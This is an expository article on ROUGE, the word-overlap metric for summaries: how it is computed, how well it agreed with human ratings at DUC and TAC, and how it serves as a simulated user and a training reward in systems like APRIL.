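# ROUGE as a stand-in for human judgement of summaries, and what happens when it is optimised

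## What ROUGE measures and what it means to use it as a user's utility

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of automatic scores for machine-written summaries. Each score counts the words, or short sequences of words, that a summary shares with one or more summaries written by people. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004, and it soon became the standard way to measure progress in automatic summarisation. According to *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), a short history of how researchers test machine-written text, the field expected every summarisation paper to report ROUGE by about 2010. Most still do; *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found it in 79% of recent summarisation papers from three conference series.

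The "understudy" in ROUGE's name stands in for a human judge. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, while the share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

### The price of asking people

People can judge summaries by reading them, but this takes a lot of time. In the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly exercise, research groups ran their summarisers on the same news stories. Lin estimated that even a simple evaluation of the 2003 summaries would take 3,000 hours of human effort, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences* (Zopf, 2018) cites this figure as a motive for automatic methods. The judgements also cover only the summaries people read, so when a program changes, people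 have to judge its new summaries too.

A reference summary is one that a person writes for others to be scored against. The person writes it once, and a computer can then compare any number of machine summaries with it. But writing reference summaries is slow. Zopf cites five hours of work for each one at DUC 2005 and says that ROUGE needs at least four to become reasonably reliable, so a single topic takes at least 20 hours and fifty topics at least 1,000.

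Using ROUGE in place of human judgement assumes that the more a text resembles the human reference, the better it is, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*. That assumption was reasonable when machine summaries were clearly worse than human ones. Reiter points out that it stops making sense once a machine's text may be better than the reference.

### Counting shared words

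An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-*n* recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also turn up in the candidate summary:

ROUGE-*n* recall = Σ min(count in candidate, count in reference) ÷ Σ count in reference

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams of the reference. The minimum stops a candidate from raising its score by repeating one word. If "minister" occurs once in the reference, it counts at most once. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words.

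ROUGE-SU4 is less strict about adjacency. It counts single words plus *skip-bigrams*, which are pairs of words in the right order with at most four other words between them:

ROUGE-SU4 recall = (matching words + matching skip-bigrams) ÷ (words + skip-bigrams in the reference)

When there are several reference summaries, ROUGE programs take either the best score or the mean. Authors report scores on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

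Take the reference "minister resigned after the vote". It has five words and four adjacent pairs. It also has ten ordered pairs, since no two of its words have more than three others between them, so ROUGE-SU4 has fifteen units to match. Here are three candidates, scored by recall:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "minister resigned after a vote" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/4 = 0.50 | (4 + 6)/15 = 0.67 |
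| B: "cabinet member quit following ballot" | 0/5 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 0/15 = 0 |
| C: "vote resigned after the minister" | 5/5 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | (5 + 3)/15 = 0.53 |

Candidate A omits only "the", so it lacks one word, two adjacent pairs and four of the ten ordered pairs in the reference. Candidate B means roughly the same as the reference but scores zero because they share no words. Candidate C is nonsense, yet it has the highest ROUGE-1 score of the three and ties with A on ROUGE-2. Only ROUGE-SU4 ranks A above C, because swapping "minister" and "vote" breaks seven of the ten ordered pairs. The unweighted average of the three scores is 0.66 for A and 0.68 for C.

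The sentences are contrived. Real summaries of one news story share names, places and numbers, so a correct paraphrase seldom scores zero. But people word their summaries differently, and this lowers their scores. Casola and colleagues took sets of human summaries of the same text and scored each one against the others with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The averages in three collections were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100, which is low for texts that the method treats as the gold standard. Nonsense can also score well. Zopf describes a 2007 experiment by Jonas Sjöbergh in which a simple program strung together frequent word pairs from the source documents. The output did not consist of meaningful sentences, but its ROUGE recall was higher than that of human summaries.

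The score also depends on whose summary is used as the reference. In a collection of 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, Casola and colleagues found that the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries of one article spanned about 35 points on average. The outputs of competing systems spanned less than 20, though the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. When they scored the systems against a single reference per article, changing the references changed the systems' ranking, sometimes so much that the two rankings were negatively correlated.

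### Recall, F1 and the length of a summary

Adding text to a candidate summary can raise its recall but never lower it, so without a length limit, a summariser that selects sentences from an article gets its highest recall by selecting all of them. *Extractive Summarization* (2017) tested this by scoring the full DUC 2002 articles as their own summaries, and found an average ROUGE-1 recall of about 91%. The best summarisers of the time, which selected sentences from the article, reached a little over half of that.

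The old remedy was to give every system the same number of words or bytes and cut off the rest. Recall then measures how well a system spends a fixed allowance. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, trace how this practice lapsed after 2015, when summarisers built on neural networks began to produce summaries of varying length. Researchers switched from recall to F1, which combines it with precision:

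precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the "summary" is a whole article of 500 words and the reference has 100 words, of which 91 match. Recall is 0.91, but precision is only 91/500 = 0.18, and F1 comes out at 0.30. (The three candidates in the table are exactly as long as their reference, so their recall, precision and F1 are identical.)

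F1 gives the absurd case a low score, but it still depends on length. Sun and colleagues varied the length of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles and found that F1 rises steeply at first and then slowly declines. The 16 systems they re-examined, most of them neural, wrote between 43 and 85 words on average, a range in which F1 is still rising. Even a program that picks sentences at random went from 24.5 to 29.6 points of ROUGE-1 F1 over that range, just by writing more. Systems can also score about the same when their summaries differ in length enough for a reader in a hurry to notice. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compares two systems with very similar ROUGE-1 F1, one of which writes summaries around 40% longer than the other's.

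### From a score to a user's choices

A *utility function* gives every possible summary of a document a number for how good it is to a user. Researchers cannot observe these numbers directly, but they can observe a *pairwise preference* by showing someone two summaries of the same document and asking which is better. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) prefer this kind of question for *APRIL*, a system that learns to summarise from the answers, because comparing two summaries takes less mental effort than rating them. A user with utility function U who makes no mistakes picks summary *a* over summary *b* whenever U(*a*) is greater than U(*b*).

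Using ROUGE as the utility means setting U to a ROUGE score, or to a weighted sum of several as in *APRIL*, and letting a program answer the questions. This program is called a *simulated user* or an *oracle*. With ROUGE-1 recall as its utility, it will always pick C over A and A over B. Using ROUGE this way relies on the strong assumption that a reader's satisfaction with a summary depends on the words it shares with another text, which the reader has probably never seen.

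Real people also make mistakes and change their minds, above all when two summaries are about equally good. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item a positive strength *v* and sets

P(*a* preferred over *b*) = v(*a*) ÷ (v(*a*) + v(*b*))

Zopf explains it with sports teams: the stronger team usually wins, but not always. If strength grows exponentially with utility, so that v = exp(U/*m*), dividing top and bottom by v(*a*) turns the formula into the logistic form:

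P(*a* preferred over *b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(U(*a*) − U(*b*))/*m*))

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. A larger *m* makes the choices noisier. Candidates C and A differ by 0.20 in ROUGE-1, so the simulated user picks the nonsense 55% of the time with *m* = 1 and 88% of the time with *m* = 0.1. A noisy user's choices depend on the size of the gaps between utilities, and not only on their order as they would for a user who never errs, so the scaling of the score becomes part of the assumption about the user.

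The model can also be used to estimate utilities from choices. If readers choose *a* over *b* in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1, which for *m* = 1 is a utility gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. With many summaries and comparisons, a program looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. A *reward model* is a model trained this way on human choices so that it can also score new outputs.

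### Agreement by system and by summary

Researchers check whether ROUGE orders summaries the way people do by correlating its scores with human ratings, which can be done in more than one way. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) separates two claims that people use a metric to support: that one system writes better summaries than another, and that one summary is better than another of the same input.

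*System-level correlation* tests the claim about systems. It is the correlation between the systems' average metric scores and their average human ratings, with both averages taken over all documents. *Summary-level correlation* tests the claim about single summaries. It is the correlation between metric scores and human ratings across the systems' summaries of one document, averaged over all documents. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, and guessing gets 50%.

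Kendall's tau is a common choice of correlation here. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one.

Suppose three systems each summarise three documents. Each cell of this invented table holds the human rating out of 5, then the ROUGE score out of 100.

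| System | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 / 60 | 4 / 30 | 5 / 35 | 4.7 / 41.7 |
| Q | 3 / 40 | 3 / 35 | 4 / 40 | 3.3 / 38.3 |
| R | 1 / 20 | 2 / 40 | 2 / 30 | 1.7 / 30.0 |

On average scores, people and ROUGE both rank P first, Q second and R third, so the system-level tau is 1. Within individual documents they agree less. ROUGE orders all three pairs correctly on document 1, none on document 2 and two on document 3. The taus are 1, −1 and 0.33, which gives a summary-level correlation of 0.11, and the pairwise agreement is five out of nine, or 56%. The averages still match because the wide, correct gaps on document 1 outweigh the narrow, mistaken ones elsewhere. Over hundreds of documents, errors in different directions cancel in much the same way, but this doesn't help a reader who has two summaries of document 2 and wants the better one.

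The claim that ROUGE correlates with human judgement therefore means little unless we know the level at which the correlation was measured. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 32 metrics on six collections of human ratings and found that the ranking of the metrics depended on how the scores were grouped. Even a system-level correlation can overstate how well a metric works. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that the usual test pools contain systems of very different quality, which are easy to rank. They surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. For systems separated by less than that, the correlation with human rankings was close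 to zero.

### Reporting, simulating, training

How much agreement is enough depends on what the metric is used for. The least demanding use is reporting results, where a team runs its finished summariser on a test set and publishes the average score. This use depends on system-level agreement, and an error in the metric puts a system in the wrong place in a table but doesn't change its summaries. The scores can still vary with the software used to compute them. *CiteBench* (2022) reports that replacing one ROUGE package with another raised the scores of the same kind of system by about 3 points, largely because only one of the packages reduces words to their stems before counting. That is six times the average improvement in the survey by Deutsch and colleagues.

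When ROUGE simulates a user, it repeatedly chooses between two summaries of the same document, and the learning system treats each choice as a fact about what the user wants. A high system-level correlation with human judgement does not ensure that these individual choices match a person's. The relevant measure is how often ROUGE and people prefer the same summary in such pairs, including pairs that are close in quality.

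Using the score as the training target demands the most of the metric, because the system then searches for whatever scores highest. The metric has to be accurate for the highest-scoring outputs, and some of those may be unlike anything people rated when they checked the metric. Candidate C is one such output. Ordinary summarisers would hardly ever produce it, so a correlation study on their summaries would not reveal the problem. Reporting a score and training on it are also not fully separate. Deutsch and colleagues observe that researchers use metrics during development to decide which ideas work, and a team that tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the highest ROUGE is optimising ROUGE by hand.

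A common method for training on a score is *reinforcement learning*. A program makes a series of choices, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself so that choices which led to high rewards become more probable. Its *policy* is the probability it gives each choice in each situation. In Gao, Meyer and Gurevych's setup for summarising, the situation is the draft so far, and at each step the program either adds a sentence from the source documents or stops. The reward is zero until the program stops, and then it is the score of the finished summary. Training aims for the policy with the highest *expected reward*, which is the probability of each possible summary times its reward, added up over all of them. The reward can be any number that a computer can calculate from the finished text, including a word count like ROUGE.

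Suppose a policy can produce only the three candidates about the minister, each with probability one third, and the reward is ROUGE-1 recall. The expected reward is (0.80 + 0 + 1.00)/3 = 0.60. Always producing A would raise it to 0.80, and always producing C would raise it to 1.00, so successful training produces a policy that always writes C, "vote resigned after the minister". With ROUGE-SU4 as the reward, the policy would always write A instead, scoring 0.67, and B would again never appear.

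## How ROUGE earned trust in the DUC and TAC evaluations

Most of the early evidence that ROUGE scores agree with human judgements came from DUC and from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which took over DUC's summarisation exercise in 2008. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran both. NIST assessors rated the competing systems' summaries, so researchers could test a metric by comparing its scores with those ratings.

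*Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) describes a typical year. The task had 48 topics, each with 20 news articles in date order. A system had to summarise the first ten articles in 100 words, then write another 100 words on the last ten for a reader who already knew the earlier news. Each topic had four reference summaries. Between 43 and 58 automatic systems took part each year from 2008 to 2011.

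### What the assessors rated

In the first years of DUC, assessors rated *coverage* by judging, unit by unit, how much of one reference summary the machine summary expressed. TAC used three ratings. NIST's *TAC 2011 AESOP Task Guidelines* (2011) define the *Pyramid* score as measuring content, *readability* as measuring linguistic quality, and *responsiveness* as measuring a combination of the two.

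To compute a Pyramid score, annotators first mark the facts in the reference summaries, counting different wordings of a fact as the same fact, such as "2 people passed away" and "two persons died" in Zopf's example. A fact's weight is the number of reference summaries that contain it. A machine summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with as many facts as the average reference. Suppose four references average five facts each, and together contain two facts of weight 4, two of weight 3, two of weight 2 and two of weight 1. The five heaviest facts have a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16, so a machine summary with facts of weight 4, 3 and 1 scores 8/16 = 0.5. Unlike ROUGE, this method can give credit for "cabinet member quit following ballot", but people have to annotate every summary.

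To score responsiveness, an assessor reads a statement of what the user wants to know and rates how well the summary meets that need, usually on a five-point scale, without using reference summaries. In *An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*, Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues (2012) expected automatic scores to agree more with Pyramid scores than with responsiveness ratings, because ROUGE and Pyramid both depend on reference summaries. Most of the results below fit that expectation.

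### Lin's validation and the TAC 2011 figures

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, tested 17 variants of the score on the DUC data of 2001 to 2003. For each task, Lin calculated the system-level correlation between ROUGE and the coverage ratings. The main measure was Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how close the points lie to a straight line. These are the results for three variants, with all the available references and no words left out:

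| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

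The figures of 0.98 and 0.99 come from a single task. Correlations were lower and varied a lot from year to year for summaries of several articles, the kind TAC later asked for. Lin suggested that this was partly because of the human ratings. Assessors had rated at least 149 summaries per system in the single-article tasks but only about 30 in most of the others, which may be too few for a stable average. The 2002 task with several articles had 59 per system, and its correlations were higher.

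Small changes in the counting also affected the correlation with human judgement. When Lin left out *stop words* (very common words such as "the" and "of"), the ROUGE-1 correlation for multi-document summaries in 2001 rose from 0.53 to 0.87, but the ROUGE-2 correlation in 2002 fell from 0.88 to 0.85. Lin called achieving high correlation on multi-document summaries an open research topic.

Coverage was also a convenient rating for ROUGE to match. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, points out that coverage is itself a kind of recall, so testing against it may favour recall-based metrics. Coverage also ignores order, so an assessor could give a summary the same score after its sentences were shuffled.

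The best-known later figures come from TAC 2011, which included a contest for automatic metrics called AESOP (Automatically Evaluating Summaries of Peers). According to ShafieiBavani, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantically Motivated Approach to Compute ROUGE Scores*, 25 metrics took part, with ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 among the three baselines. The test data consisted of summaries by 51 systems on 44 topics, with four references per topic. Ng and Abrecht (2015), in *Better Summarization Evaluation with Word Embeddings for ROUGE*, report how the systems' ROUGE-SU4 scores correlated with each human rating. The last column of this table converts their values of Kendall's tau into pairwise agreement, assuming no ties:

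| Human rating | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | 0.98 | 0.74 | 87% |
| Responsiveness | 0.95 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Readability | 0.78 | 0.29 | 65% |

ROUGE-SU4 put about one pair of systems in eight in the wrong order, despite a Pearson correlation of 0.98. Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers, so if a few systems are much worse than the rest on both scales, it will be high even when the order among the better systems is partly wrong. This may also explain why readability had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 but a tau of only 0.29.

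The kind of system mattered too. Ng and Abrecht note a strong bias in the TAC data towards *extractive* systems, which copy sentences from the articles. Such systems do little paraphrasing, so the data barely tested ROUGE's main weakness. (Researchers re-examined ROUGE later, once neural systems that write their own sentences were common.)

### Which variant to trust

Owczarzak and colleagues looked for the most accurate ROUGE variant for TAC. For every pair of systems from 2008 to 2011, they checked whether ROUGE and the human ratings gave the same system the higher average. ROUGE-2 agreed with Pyramid on 89% of pairs and with responsiveness on 83%. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-SU4 were within two points of those figures. When a system was paired with a human writer, ROUGE-1 did best, with 99% agreement against 96% for ROUGE-SU4 and 94% for ROUGE-2, probably because people reword what they read, which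 removes more matching word pairs than matching single words.

Overall figures for ROUGE's agreement with human ratings average over easy and hard comparisons. Owczarzak and colleagues found that when two systems were less than 0.013 apart in ROUGE-2 (1.3 points on the 100-point scale), ROUGE ranked the wrong one higher about half the time. When the gap was above 0.04, the ROUGE ranking always matched the human ratings.

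Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, repeated the test on the same four years but kept only the top 30 systems in each task. Among these systems, the best variant agreed with Pyramid on 69% of pairs and with responsiveness on 64%. These are the more relevant figures for developers, who mostly want to compare good systems with each other.

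Rankel and colleagues also asked whether ROUGE found the same *statistically significant* differences as people, meaning gaps too large to be plausibly explained by the choice of test topics. ROUGE-3 and ROUGE-4, which researchers almost never reported, matched the human ratings on 70% to 74% of pairs of systems. Those percentages are a little inflated, because most pairs of good systems did not differ significantly. In one of the 2011 tasks, only five of the 435 pairs differed significantly in responsiveness, so a metric that never found any difference would have been right 99% of the time. ROUGE-1 found too many significant differences, and only about a quarter of them were also significant in responsiveness.

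Graham reached a different answer again after correlating 192 variants of ROUGE with human ratings from DUC 2004, using the average of coverage and linguistic quality as the human score. The variants combined eight ways of counting with options for stemming, stop words, recall, precision or F1, and a system's mean or median score (8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2). Their correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. The best variant was ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stop words, although dozens of others were statistically tied with it. BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, reached 0.80.

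The choice of variant could change published conclusions. A 2014 comparison of twelve summarisers used the median ROUGE-2 recall, with stop words left in. When Graham rescored the systems with the best variant, the fourth-placed system moved to first and the second-placed system fell to seventh.

The best variant kept changing for several reasons. One is summary length. A ten-word summary has only nine adjacent word pairs, and a good one may share none of them with the reference, which probably explains why ROUGE-2 did poorly on that task. System quality also matters, because if all the systems mention the main names and places, single words can't separate them well, and longer sequences may do better. The best variant also depended on what the human score measured. Graham's top ROUGE variant used precision when the score included linguistic quality, but recall and F1 variants moved ahead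 when it measured coverage alone. Some of the changes are surely noise, since Lin's tasks had between 6 and 18 systems each.

So a researcher with a new task could not know in advance which variant would suit it. Combining several was a reasonable precaution, and John Conroy and Hoa Trang Dang had already proposed weighted sums of ROUGE scores in 2008. Rankel and colleagues tried a stricter rule, under which a difference counts only if it is significant under every variant in the group. They applied it to ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-4 and a variant that counts grammatical relations between words. On the data from 2008 to 2010, Pyramid confirmed 77% of the differences that passed, against 43% for ROUGE-1 alone. However, the combination found only 36% of the differences that Pyramid showed, while ROUGE-1 found 69%. Because all the variants count overlapping words, they can also share errors that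 combining them can't correct.

### Machines above people, and texts other than news

ROUGE can also score human summaries. Lin's software compares each person's summary with those of the other reference writers, and for a fair comparison it leaves out one reference at a time when it scores machines. Zopf reports that at TAC 2008, both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 scored automatic systems above the human summaries. Owczarzak and colleagues consider distinguishing human from machine summaries a basic sanity test for any metric, because machine summaries were clearly worse at the time.

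This is compatible with ROUGE-2 being right in 94% of human–machine comparisons. TAC 2008 had 58 systems and eight human writers, which makes 464 pairs, so 94% accuracy would mean about 28 errors. These presumably involved the systems with the highest ROUGE scores. If so, ROUGE was least reliable for high-scoring systems, and a system trained to raise its ROUGE score would end up among them.

All of this evidence concerns news. In 2008 Feifan Liu and Yang Liu tested ROUGE on summaries of meetings. Zopf cites their work as a sign that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement may not be significant outside news. Owczarzak and colleagues mention an earlier case, from 2006, in which automatic evaluation made machine summaries of meetings look as good as human ones.

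In *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, Cohan and Goharian (2016) tested ROUGE on biomedical papers. They ran nine well-known summarisers on 20 articles from TAC 2014, each with four reference summaries, and had two annotators prepare the Pyramid facts. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with Pyramid, and ROUGE-SU, the family that includes ROUGE-SU4, had 0.60. With so few systems, chance alone could produce correlations of that size, and Lin gives 0.63 as the threshold for ten systems. Cohan and Goharian suggest that people summarising a long paper use more of their own terminology, and they conclude that ROUGE is not reliable for scientific summaries. However, some variants did much better in their experiment, with ROUGE-2 reaching 0.82 and ROUGE-3 reaching 0.88.

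### Choosing between two summaries

The DUC and TAC figures so far compare whole systems. Zopf tested metrics on the choice a simulated user has to make, between two summaries of the same documents. The test used the first four topics from DUC 2004 and the first four from TAC 2009. Assessors had already rated every machine summary for content, from 1 to 5 at DUC and from 1 to 10 at TAC. Zopf measured how often each metric ranked a pair of summaries in the same order as these ratings, leaving out ties.

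ROUGE was right on 56% to 67% of pairs, depending on the variant and the data. The paper's text attributes some of these figures to different variants than its table does, so the range is safer to quote than any one variant's result. A method that used no human input, comparing only the word frequencies of the summary and the source articles, was right on 48% of pairs for the DUC topics and 57% for the TAC topics.

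Zopf's own method used comparisons between sentences instead of reference summaries. For each topic, annotators saw 200 random pairs of sentences from the source articles and chose the one with the more important information. This took a little under an hour per topic, while four reference summaries would take 20 hours or more. A program applied each answer to similar sentences as well and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gave every sentence a score. For a summary sentence that was not in the articles, the program used the score of the most similar sentence that was. A summary's score was the average of its sentences' scores, weighted by length and reduced for repetition.

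This method was right on 67.3% of the DUC pairs and 68.8% of the TAC pairs, compared with 65.1% and 67.4% for the best ROUGE results in the table. The advantage is small, and because each set has only four topics, it could easily change with different ones. The time the method saves is a stronger argument for using it than its accuracy.

Zopf also had a program answer the questions about sentences by choosing whichever sentence was more similar to one in the reference summaries. With 1,000 such answers per topic and no new human input, the method got 71.6% on the DUC topics, which beat ROUGE, but only 64.4% on the TAC topics, which was worse than ROUGE's best variant.

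Even the Pyramid method, in which people annotate every summary by hand, agreed with human ratings on only 71.5% of the TAC pairs, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling for these percentages. The two careful human procedures disagreed on the other pairs either because ratings of single summaries are noisy or because the procedures value different things. The best ROUGE variant came within about four percentage points of Pyramid on those topics.

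ROUGE was a sensible choice for ranking the news summarisers of that era by the average content of their output, as long as researchers looked only at large gaps. But Zopf's figures meant that, when used in place of a reader's judgement, it would contradict the human ratings at least one time in three.

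## A simulated user built from three ROUGE scores

An interactive summariser asks its user questions and adapts the summary to the answers. This is useful because people disagree about what a summary should contain. *Joint Optimization of User-desired Content in Multi-document Summaries* (P.V.S. and Meyer, 2017) cites two studies of how far people agree on which content is important. They found agreement of 0.13 and 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To develop and test their system, P.V.S. and Meyer replaced the user with a program that looks up the answers in a reference summary.

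### A user who marks word pairs

Their system works in rounds. It first weights each pair of adjacent words by the number of source articles that contain it. It then uses *integer linear programming*, a method for finding the best set of yes-or-no decisions under fixed limits, to select the sentences whose word pairs have the greatest total weight within the length limit. The user reads the result and marks the word pairs that matter. In the simplest version, marked pairs get the maximum weight, the other pairs on display drop to zero, and the system selects sentences again. More elaborate versions use the early rounds to show the user word pairs they haven't judged yet.

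In the experiments, the simulated user marked a word pair if it occurred in the reference summary and ignored it otherwise. Each topic had reference summaries written by different people, and each summary represented a different user.

P.V.S. and Meyer simulated the user because a study with real people would cost too much, given the number of settings they wanted to compare, and because a simulation lets researchers study the problem under controlled conditions. They had four versions of the system, four datasets and two kinds of feedback, which makes 32 combinations, each with up to ten rounds for every topic and reference summary. A real person would get tired and remember the articles from earlier runs. The program gives the same answers every time, so any difference in the results comes from the systems.

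On the DUC 2004 topics, ten rounds with the best version raised ROUGE-2 from 0.090 to 0.180, and the simulated user marked only about 14 word pairs per summary. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because ROUGE-2 counts word pairs from the reference, and the simulated user identifies those pairs for the system.

P.V.S. and Meyer also worked out how well any system of this kind could do. For each reference summary, they found the selection of article sentences that scored highest on ROUGE-2. On DUC 2004, these selections averaged 0.470 on ROUGE-1, 0.212 on ROUGE-2 and 0.185 on ROUGE-SU4.

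### Three scores in one utility

In APRIL, the user no longer marks word pairs but compares two whole summaries of about 100 words and picks the better one. To simulate this, Gao and colleagues needed a utility for every possible summary, and they built it from three ROUGE scores:

U* = ROUGE-1 ÷ 0.47 + ROUGE-2 ÷ 0.22 + ROUGE-SU4 ÷ 0.18

The scores run from 0 to 1. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), a longer article on the same system, specifies that they are recall scores averaged over the reference summaries. The 2018 paper justifies using ROUGE by citing Zopf for a high correlation with human preferences, but in Zopf's own test ROUGE was right on about two-thirds of pairs at best.

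The divisors are close to P.V.S. and Meyer's figures for ideal selections. A summary whose scores equal the divisors gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so an ideal extractive summary should have a U* of about 3. Dividing the scores balances them. ROUGE-1 is usually more than twice as high as either of the other two, so it would make up most of a plain sum. Gao and colleagues did not fit the weights to readers' preferences.

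Even so, the weights determine how much a gain in one ROUGE score makes up for a loss in another. One point (0.01) of ROUGE-SU4 counts as much as 0.47/0.18, or about 2.6, points of ROUGE-1, and one point of ROUGE-2 counts as much as about 2.1. The simulated user will therefore accept a summary that loses two points of ROUGE-1 if it gains one point of ROUGE-2, though there is no evidence that any reader would.

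Here is how U* scores the three candidates for the reference "minister resigned after the vote":

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 part | ROUGE-2 part | ROUGE-SU4 part | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "minister resigned after a vote" | 1.70 | 2.27 | 3.70 | 7.7 |
| B: "cabinet member quit following ballot" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: "vote resigned after the minister" | 2.13 | 2.27 | 2.96 | 7.4 |

Unlike the unweighted average of the three scores, the weighting puts A ahead of the nonsense in C. But the gap between A and C is small, and the correct paraphrase in B still scores zero. A and C score far above 3 because they are five-word sentences made almost entirely of words from the reference. A word-for-word copy of a single reference would score about 12.2. Real extractive summaries can't come close because they have to use sentences from the articles.

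U* also has no direct penalty for bad writing. In the 2019 article, Gao and colleagues multiply it by 10/3 so that an ideal summary scores about 10. One of their examples, a summary about the US Supreme Court nominee Clarence Thomas, scores 6.52 even though it contains the same sentence twice in a row and breaks off in the middle of another. Repeating a sentence hurts the score only because, under a length limit, it takes up space that could have gone to new matching words.

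### Perfect and noisy users

Gao and colleagues noted that earlier work on learning from preferences assumed a user who never makes mistakes. They considered this unrealistic and tested three kinds of simulated user. The two that can make mistakes came from a 2010 paper by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier.

The *perfect oracle* always picks the summary with the higher U*.

The *constant noisy oracle* picks at random with probability *c* and otherwise picks the summary with the higher U*. A random pick is still right half the time, so

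P(better summary chosen) = 1 − c/2

They used *c* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3, which give error rates of 5% and 15%. These rates are the same whether the two summaries are nearly equal or very different.

The *logistic noisy oracle* makes more mistakes when the two summaries are close in U*. It follows the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model, with U* as the utility and *m* set to 0.3 or 1. Candidate A scores 0.32 higher than candidate C in U*, so the perfect oracle always picks A, and the constant noisy oracles pick it 95% and 85% of the time. The logistic oracles pick it 74% of the time with *m* = 0.3 and 58% with *m* = 1.

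These errors are all random. If the program asked about A and C often enough, most answers would favour A, even from the noisiest user. None of the simulated users has a consistent preference that differs from U*, such as for B or for summaries that read smoothly.

### From choices to a ranking

APRIL works in two phases. In the first, *active preference learning*, the program chooses which questions to ask and uses the answers to rank the possible summaries.

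Before any questions, the program makes about 10,000 summaries of a topic by selecting sentences at random. In the simulation, it also computes their ROUGE scores, which, as the notes to the code by Gao and colleagues explain, serve to simulate the user's preferences. The learning part of the program never sees these scores or the reference summaries. It represents each summary *y* as a list of 200 numbers, φ(*y*), based on the word pairs it contains, and estimates the summary's utility as a weighted sum of those numbers, *w*·φ(*y*). Each round then has three steps:

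1. The program converts each estimated utility into a probability that the summary is the best one, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*w*·φ(*y*))). It asks about the summaries whose probability is closest to one half, because it is least certain about those.
2. The user picks one of the two.
3. The program adjusts the weights *w* so that the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest probability to all the answers so far.

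Ten answers are too few to determine 200 weights, so the final ranking mixes the learned utility with a formula from earlier work. The formula rewards a summary for covering the source articles and penalises repetition. The learned utility has a weight of 0.3 after 10 questions and 0.7 after 100. When Gao and colleagues left the formula out, no method of choosing questions produced a better ranking after ten answers than the formula alone gives with none.

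They compared four ways of choosing questions on the 50 topics of DUC 2004, with five simulated users and with 10 or 100 questions per topic, which takes up to 110,000 answers. Readers in the 2019 user study needed 43 seconds per comparison, so the same experiment with people would take about 1,300 hours. Simulation also provided the true position of all 10,000 summaries in the user's ranking, which no group of readers could do.

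The formula alone put 60% of pairs in the same order as U*. Asking about the least certain summaries was the best method in nearly every setting. With a perfect user, it raised agreement to 63% after ten answers and 71% after a hundred. With the noisiest user, a hundred answers raised it only to 61%. These percentages are converted from Kendall's tau.

### From a ranking to a summary

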